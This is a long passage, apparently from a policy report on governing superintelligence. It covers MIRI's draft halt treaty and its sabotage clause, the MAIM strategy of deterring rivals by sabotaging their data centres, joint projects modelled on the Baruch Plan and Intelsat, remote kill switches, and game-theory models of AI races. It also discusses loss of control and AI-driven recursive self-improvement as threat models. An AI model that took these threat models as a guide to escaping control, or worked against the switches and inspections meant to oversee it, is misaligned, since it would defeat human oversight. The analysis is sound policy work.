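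The logic of banning research is sound, because a limit on compute alone would eventually have to cover computers in people's homes. But the ban has to be almost complete, since a method discovered in one country works in all of them. A single invention can also use up years of safety margin. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Scher called checking such a ban one of the plan's weak points.

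The loss of scientific freedom is a serious objection to restricting research, and Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to avoid the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Most researchers obey the law and want to keep their jobs, so the draft's supporters expect cutting off funding and publication to be quite effective.

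The precedents do not show that such a law would work or survive in court. The biologists at Asilomar set their own limits, and their field was small, whereas about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. The Supreme Court has never clearly tested the American rule on nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI methods are already in textbooks and on millions of computers. A legislature could still decide that the danger justifies such a law.

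The ban could also slow the research that a halt is meant to make time for. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, partly to make AI do what people want. It then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. An official would have struggled to decide whether it was safety work or a step towards more capable AI. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but a new alignment technique is often a new training method, which would need approval before anyone could try it on a larger model.

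### Countries that stay out

A halt has to bind nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

The draft would discourage countries from staying outside. Members could buy AI chips, subject to monitoring, while sales to other countries would be forbidden by default. In a reply to critics, MIRI adds that members could share their computing facilities with poorer countries and ban imports of AI services from countries that refused to join. Its main argument is that outsiders would run short of advanced chips, because a few American, Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies control the hardest steps in making them. If those countries and China took part, no outsider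 could produce comparable chips for a long time, and the ones it already owned would wear out.

This is one of the stronger answers in the debate because it relies on existing bottlenecks, but it assumes that both superpowers want the agreement. MIRI also concedes that researchers could move to countries outside the coalition and keep improving methods there, although it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to compensate for the shortage.

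### Enforcement

If one member suspects another of hiding a data centre, it sends a question under Article XI, and the other has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. Article X protects whistleblowers and limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

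Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, or in an emergency, it may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat has gone. It may not annex territory or try to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

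Critics fear that this could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against programmes they consider intolerable, as when Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely than an unspoken threat would.

That answer is reasonable for a small country with no powerful allies but poor for a state with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have. A country outside the agreement has also not promised not to retaliate, and most lawyers would question whether a data centre is grounds for self-defence under the UN Charter. A false alarm is another danger, because five days is a short time to prove that a secret laboratory does not exist.

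The Council's voting rule would also let China and the United States each veto inspections on their own soil, because both must agree to every decision, including each challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, the two countries most able to build superintelligence would be the hardest to inspect against their will. If one vetoed an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own spies and, as a last resort, military force.

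### From first talks to a full halt

No government is ready to sign this agreement. Scher and colleagues therefore sketch a six-stage path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals or elections with AI. Each country starts to track its own chips, and research on methods of checking begins.
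2. The two governments set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
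6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Arms control has often developed in a similar way. The early steps are worth taking even for governments that never intend to stop. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is at the beginning of the first stage. In 2024 the two countries had already agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

The plan's slow pace makes a halt politically possible but also harder to enforce. Only the fourth stage imposes a halt, and the plan sets no date for it. Scher said in his talk that the agreement might come too late, after AI had begun to do most AI research and chips had spread to more places. He also worried that a government expecting inspectors in a year would use that time to build a secret data centre.

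MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss. This is true, but hard to plan for. The attack on Hugging Face led to petitions, an accord and a dialogue, but no binding limit on training. Drafting the agreement in advance would at least save time if a worse incident changed leaders' minds.

eva b describes another proposal, in which middle powers would act without waiting for the superpowers. They would form a coalition that restricts trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it, to press them into joining a system of checks such as MIRI's. The Netherlands and South Korea would have leverage because of their chip industries. But they depend on American technology and protection, so a trade fight with Washington over AI could hurt them badly before it changed American policy.

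### How a halt would end

Critics suspect that a temporary ban would become permanent. The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. They accept that a five-year pause could substantially reduce the risk but doubt it would be enough. They argue that leaders can shorten a long halt if progress is good, but a short one may expire before the work is done.

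They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have been solving problems successfully for years, and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should be strong safeguards against misuse and theft, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

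The articles contain none of these conditions. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models and propose different limits, and Article XIV requires a review conference every three years, but any fundamental change needs the consent of the whole Council. Either superpower could therefore prolong the halt after everyone else was satisfied. The first condition may also be impossible to meet in full, because a method that works on weaker models could still fail on the first superintelligence. Someone who thinks the likely alternative is extinction can accept a halt with no known end, but the answer is weak for anyone less certain. The draft would be more persuasive if it included written tests and a date by which the Council had to apply them.

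A halt could also collapse. A member may withdraw with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Neither superpower would probably meet that condition. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

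If the halt did end as planned, the public might have no part in the decision. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for both scientific consensus and strong public support, but the proposed conditions for ending the halt include only the first of these. Two governments could agree between themselves to end it, and one of them does not hold competitive national elections.

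## Deterrence by sabotage and a joint international project

In MIRI's draft treaty, sabotage is a last resort for when inspections and sanctions have failed. Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage from the start, without the treaty. Others want governments to build advanced AI together, so that no member has a rival project to fear. Both ideas give control to states, and neither depends on companies keeping their promises or on a general ban.

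### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deterrence by sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

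Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the system to invent weapons that nobody else could resist, perhaps including a way to find and destroy other countries' nuclear missiles. Both outcomes threaten the government's survival, so it has good reason to sabotage the project before the rival finishes it. The rival can foresee this and should therefore not try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, and that this deterrence needs no treaty.

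"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", its term for recursive self-improvement with no people involved. Its example is a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

A campaign of sabotage would begin with spies finding out what the rival was doing. If they found something alarming, their government could secretly spoil the training of a model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to missile strikes on the same targets, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that missiles would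 probably not be necessary.

The threat works only if governments can see and damage each other's projects and know roughly what would provoke an attack. The ability to do damage is the easiest of these conditions to meet today. A frontier data centre is too large and hot to hide, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could also sabotage the underground site during construction.

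Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep data centres vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each open to retaliation and so less tempted to strike first. The equivalent for AI would be an understanding that nobody fortifies data centres. Governments would also put new ones far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. For similar reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose making AI companies secure against a superpower's spies. Doing so would also take years and drive away the Chinese citizens who make up at least 10% of researchers at most American AI companies.

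This advice conflicts with most other plans for AI safety. Anthropic, for instance, is trying to make its model weights harder to steal. If its security kept Chinese intelligence from seeing what the company was building, Beijing would have to guess, and under MAIM it might attack out of fear.

The argument also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted this, partly because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) replied to them and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that a recursion could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Nobody knows whether it would, but a government's fear that it might is enough to start the process Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

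### Unclear thresholds and hidden projects

Progress towards superintelligence comes in many small steps, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a single, unmistakable event. A government that wants to punish a rival for going too far therefore has to decide which step was too many. This is the main objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who also helped write MIRI's draft agreement. A country could advance gradually without ever doing anything alarming enough to justify an attack. A red line against AI research ability would forbid much of ordinary progress, because a model trained to be better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. A red line at fully automated research would come so late that a government might have little time to react.

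Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic supports his argument. A Chinese official who followed it closely would have struggled to name the day the company crossed a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, long enough to interfere. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. If a country did misjudge the limit on AI, it would learn of its mistake through a small act of sabotage.

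The power grid is a weaker example than it looks because everyone would notice a national blackout, and the only uncertainty is how bad it would have to be for the government to carry out its threat. With AI, the government making the threat may not know that anything has happened.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, examines that difficulty. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a country can also get ahead through better methods. DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, having spent far less than American companies did on comparable models. Arnold writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, or might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late.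 Espionage adds another problem, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections, which would reduce both mistakes. MIRI's essay calls this circular. A government wants inspections because it can't see what its rivals are doing, and for the same reason it can't credibly threaten to punish them for it. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as factories or ports, but then a dispute over AI would put much more at risk.

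Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hidden progress and false alarms would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. China and the United States would indeed spy on and fear each other anyway, and talks about which projects each finds intolerable could prevent some accidents. But a false alarm does more harm when it reaches a government that has already prepared to act on it.

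### Would the threat deter anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the RAND Corporation's critique, appeared in March 2025, the same month as the strategy it criticizes. One of its objections is that a country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it might as well go ahead with the project.

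If a government values success at a hundred times what it would lose if saboteurs destroyed the project, going ahead is the better choice on average unless the chance of successful sabotage is above about 99%. Abecassis points out that real governments are often more cautious and might give up at much lower odds. But he also doubts that saboteurs could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Stuxnet, the most famous attack of this kind, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither side managed to stop the other.

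If sabotage only delays a project, a government that wants to deter it has to threaten something worse. The later steps of the escalation ladder serve this purpose, but they are also the most likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. That government would have to protect its data centres with money it could otherwise spend on research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps", which for a nuclear power could be catastrophic.

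Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND critique and adds an alternative. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence first could also prevent the attack, so each side would feel pressure to strike early. He and his colleagues had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Peace in the Cold War depended on each superpower being able to retaliate after any first strike, so that neither gained by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Like MIRI's draft, this comparison offers little guidance on attacking a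 country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and spread out and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Their advice on data centres is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's.

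The disagreement depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and much less useful in others, so that no country suddenly gains complete supremacy. If he is right, a pre-emptive attack would be a terrible risk for little benefit. But if one country could gain supremacy suddenly, the hardened data centres he favours would protect the project that other countries most needed to stop.

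Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and after that a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that nobody should count on sabotage to slow AI down, though governments should still prepare for the possibility.

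Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give both countries a reason to accept inspections, and perhaps switches that would let either country turn off a dangerous project. A jointly run project would go much further, and it has a famous precedent.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent an arms race. A country can use uranium in a power station or a bomb, and the early stages of work on either look much the same. The advisers instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every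 dangerous activity, starting with uranium mining.

Ownership would have made inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether its purpose was peaceful. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that an international monopoly on AI would likewise need less intrusive monitoring than a set of limits on national projects, though it might erode national sovereignty. The paper also finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

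The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted certain punishment that no country could veto.

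Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. This mattered greatly to the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted and had little other protection there. Under Baruch's rule, a majority consisting mostly of America's friends could have declared the Soviet Union in violation and authorised action against it. Baruch had a point too, because a treaty offers other countries little security if the worst offender can veto its enforcement.

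The two governments also disagreed about who should disarm first. Baruch proposed setting up the Authority in stages, with the United States ending bomb production and disposing of its stock only once the controls were working. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners inspect its territory and take over its uranium mines. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American side of the bargain "a pinky promise". If the process had broken down halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have learned a good deal about Soviet industry.

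Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out the details of control afterwards. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb at the time, and the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check for one.

Inspection was the third obstacle. Stalin's government kept even ordinary economic statistics secret, and an Authority with the right to search for hidden mines and factories would have learned about much more than uranium. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear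 facilities but does not own them.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had been growing since early 1945, and their interests conflicted around the world. The American administration had already given up whatever hope it had in international control by the time Baruch made his speech in mid-1946. Better drafting, such as a compromise on the veto, would not have removed these causes.

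Zaidi and Dafoe still draw some encouragement from the episode, because an idea that would normally have seemed absurd became the official policy of the most powerful country in the world within a year of Hiroshima. They warn that some of the policy's supporters were cynical, and that AI may be harder to control. Private companies develop AI, it is already in use everywhere, and no disaster like Hiroshima has shown people the danger. Its military value may also have no natural limit. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, more of them add little, but a country with good AI will probably still want better AI. The great powers do know much more about each other than they did in 1946, which makes control easier in one respect.

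### Modern plans for a joint project

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the closest modern equivalent of the Baruch Plan in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, fund the consortium jointly and share the benefits. Companies could still develop narrower systems. Hausenloy and colleagues present MAGIC as an end goal and do not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree to it, the problem that defeated Baruch's plan.

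*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines a joint project that was actually built. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The Americans had the technology and the money to do this alone, but they chose to share because they wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by Washington would have undermined that effort.

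Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

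The United States had accepted this arrangement on its partners' condition that everyone would renegotiate it later. They did, and from 1973 the American share could not exceed 40%. This is one of the more hopeful precedents, since a dominant country agreed to give up its control on a schedule and did so. But the stakes were far lower, because losing a vote on satellites did not threaten American security the way losing a vote on superintelligence might.

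Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, uses this history to propose a plan. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote according to how much they had invested, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. The United States would run the project day to day, and other members would have real influence over only a few decisions. Forethought thinks this arrangement makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. MacAskill believes most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI, combined with limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

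With a 52% share, the United States would win every ordinary vote. Protection against American abuse therefore depends on which decisions need wider support, and on whether other members physically control some of the chips and model weights. If they do not, the United States could ignore a vote it had lost.

China presents a bigger problem. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 set up its own system, Intersputnik, which stayed small and harmed nobody. But a Chinese project outside an AI version of Intelsat would restart the race. And if MAIM's reasoning is right, Beijing would see an American-led monopoly on AGI as a target for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues make that objection to a purely American project, and adding Britain and Japan would not reassure China much.

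The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal from 2026, tries to combine a joint project with the threat of sabotage. A new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and develop safe AI there. Its structure follows that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a joint authority in the 1950s. A strong executive would make decisions quickly, but member governments could overrule its most important decisions and a parliament could dismiss it.

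If a country broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Members would also hold switches that could turn off the data centres remotely, and a minority of perhaps 30% could use them. In an organisation of 20 countries, any six could stop a project that alarmed them, but the United States and China could not do so without other members. A country that had lost all trust in the organisation could still attack the data centres with missiles, so they would be built far from cities.

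Baruch feared that one country would use a veto to block action against itself. With the switches, neither a superpower nor a majority of governments could protect a dangerous project. The risk is that six governments might turn off everyone's computers to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half, which would make such abuse less likely but would also make a dangerous project harder to stop. The switches would also be a tempting target for hackers.

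Its plan for getting started is less convincing. To persuade the superpowers to join, France, Britain and other European countries would form an early coalition and announce, in deliberately vague terms, which AI projects might lead them to intervene. The US government seems unlikely to believe that France would attack a data centre in Texas, and if it did, it might protect the data centre instead of joining.

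### The companies and the race

Under MAIM, AI companies would stay in private hands and keep selling their products, but their buildings would become military targets. A government might tell a company to build its next data centre in a desert, leave it unprotected and accept that foreign spies would read the company's messages, and shareholders would presumably object. The company's research plans could also become a diplomatic matter, since an ambitious experiment might provoke an attack on the country.

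MAGIC would end private development of the most advanced AI. The Intelsat model would restrict companies less. Intelsat hired private firms by competition to build its satellites, and a private company set up by the US government managed the system. OpenAI or Google could similarly become contractors to an international project, though they could no longer train a frontier model outside it. The multi-sovereign design would move all AI research above a certain amount of computing power to supervised sites, and it would lower that limit as methods improved. A company with a large data centre today would eventually have to move its research to one of these sites or give it up.

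Countries would remain rivals under all of these designs. MAIM turns a race between companies into a contest between governments, in which each tries to stay close to the other without provoking it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the superpowers to keep competing, but over chip factories and military drones rather than superintelligence. The Intelsat model would end the race among companies in the member countries but leave a race against China. MAGIC and the multi-sovereign organisation could end the race altogether if both superpowers joined. Their members would then compete for votes, staff and shares of the computing power, which would be much safer than racing to build superintelligence.

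To form a joint project, the United States would have to hand over its largest data centres while it was still ahead, without knowing whether China had hidden some of its own. China would have to open its laboratories to foreigners while American companies still had the better models. The two countries could transfer their chips in stages, with inspectors confirming each stage before the next one began. However, Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on the order of the stages for nuclear control, even when only the United States had the bomb.

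## When restraint is the rational choice

Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other's country to give something up first. Such caution can be rational even when both sides would do better by holding back together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this caution is rational and what would change that.

### A worked example

Suppose two companies or countries are developing AI that will bring benefits worth 100 in total. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pace its development or race. If they choose alike, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster, such as losing control of a powerful system, from 5% if both pace to 20% if one races and 30% if both race. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by L.

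A party's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus the chance of disaster times L. (For simplicity, the parties keep their shares even after a disaster.)

| Choices | Expected payoff | At L = 100 | At L = 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | 50 − 0.05L each | 45 each | 37.5 each |
| One races: payoff to the racer | 80 − 0.2L | 60 | 30 |
| One races: payoff to the pacer | 20 − 0.2L | 0 | −30 |
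| Both race | 50 − 0.3L each | 20 each | −25 each |

At L = 100, each party loses as much in a disaster as the whole prize is worth. A party that expects its rival to pace can get 45 by pacing too, or 60 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it gets nothing by pacing and 20 by racing. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 20 each, when they could have had 45 each by pacing. A mere promise to pace doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each party gains by breaking it.

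At L = 250, a party that expects its rival to pace gets 37.5 by pacing and only 30 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it loses 25 by racing and 30 by pacing. Each party therefore wants to do whatever it thinks the other will do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), think competition between the United States and China is more like this than like a race. In their account, part of the reward for cooperating is avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one country overestimates the threat from the other.

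Two comparisons set the boundaries between these games. If its rival paces, a party that races raises its share by 30 and the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile only if 0.15L is less than 30, or L is below 200. If its rival races, joining in also raises its share by 30 but adds only 10 points of risk, so racing is worthwhile as long as L is below 300. The parties therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 200 and a stag hunt when it is between 200 and 300. Above 300, pacing is best whatever the rival does. At L = 400, for instance, a party whose rival races loses 60 by pacing and 70 by racing.

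In the stag hunt, a party should pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is greater than 600/L − 2. This threshold is about 86% for L = 210, 40% for L = 250 and 7% for L = 290, so two governments that agree they are in a stag hunt may still need very different amounts of reassurance.

### Penalties and repeated play

At L = 100, a party that races while its rival paces gains 15, the difference between 60 and 45. A law or treaty can remove that gain by punishing racers. Mutual restraint then holds if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least 15. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 30 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be 150, which is more than the whole prize.

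An expected penalty of 15 still leaves some risk of a race. If the penalty also applies when both parties race, each gets 5 by racing and nothing by pacing alone, so a party that expects the other to race will race too. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It would have to reach 20 to make pacing at least as good as racing whatever the other party does.

Parties that face each other repeatedly can also punish cheating themselves. Each can promise to pace until the other races, and to race in every round after that. With the payoffs for L = 100, a party that cheats gets 60 once and then 20 a round, instead of the 45 a round it would get if both kept pacing. Cheating brings no gain on average if there is always at least a 37.5% chance of another round.

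*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), adapts this reasoning to a prize that can be won only once. In its model, two countries choose in each round between normal and accelerated development. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until then both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and normal development brings high returns in the meantime. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive, the threat of later punishment deters less. Governments that wait to negotiate until AGI looks close would lose much of the benefit of repeated play.

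### Companies, governments and liability

A company deciding whether to race counts only its own losses, which may be a small part of society's. Suppose a disaster would cost a country 250 but cost the company that caused it only 100, because that is all the company owns. The government then faces a stag hunt, while the company faces a prisoner's dilemma. If a foreign rival holds back, the company gains 15 by racing anyway, but its country loses 7.5. A government could therefore sincerely want mutual restraint while its own companies had good commercial reasons to race.

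Liability narrows this gap by making the company pay for harm to others. If the company also expected to pay 100 in damages after a disaster, its own L would rise to 200, the level at which the game becomes a stag hunt. But in the example, the disaster already takes everything the company owns, so it couldn't pay the damages. Liability therefore works best for accidents a developer can afford to pay for, like the Hugging Face attack, and worst for the disasters that matter most here.

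Legislators could make developers pay earlier. Compulsory insurance would cost a reckless company more than a careful one, if insurers could tell them apart. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, although Congress capped their total liability. Courts could also award extra damages for near misses, charging a developer for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the servers it damaged. In the example, an expected charge of 15 for racing would be enough to keep the company to mutual restraint. But a judge would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened.

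Even well-designed liability can't resolve the competition between countries. An American court can make an American company more careful but has little power over a Chinese competitor, and a company that expects its competitor to race may still race. Governments also tend to ignore losses that fall on foreigners.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Developers can skip some safety tests without skipping all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a sliding scale. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

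A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how able any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1. The reason is that cutting safety improves a team's chance of beating the others, while the extra risk matters to it only if it would have won anyway, which is unlikely with many competitors.

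Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, which makes the range of abilities twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability known | Each knows its own | All abilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
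| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely in this table, except when two ignorant teams choose full safety. This supports proposals to merge projects or build trust between them. But when teams know only their own ability, and ability matters far more than risk-taking, adding competitors slightly reduces the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

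Surprisingly, teams are at least as safe when they know nothing about any team's ability, including their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. When all abilities are public, the leading team chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the second-place team, so it takes more risks when a rival is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than each team knowing only its own ability if enmity is low and ability matters little.

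This is a problem for plans that rely on openness. When METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, that gave every competitor a possible reason to hurry. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they have no use for evidence that a rival is keeping one. In a stag hunt, that evidence allows both sides to hold back. A good inspector would therefore confirm that a developer is within the agreed limits while revealing as little as possible about its progress.

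### Is superintelligence a stag hunt?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, over superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that together they make a race extremely dangerous.

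A nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack before the project was finished, which is also the reasoning behind deterrence by sabotage. An AI able to defeat any army could destroy the country that built it if people lost control of it. If they kept control, the company, project leader or officials in charge could use it to stage a coup. A country that raced China to protect democracy could therefore lose its own democracy even if it won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

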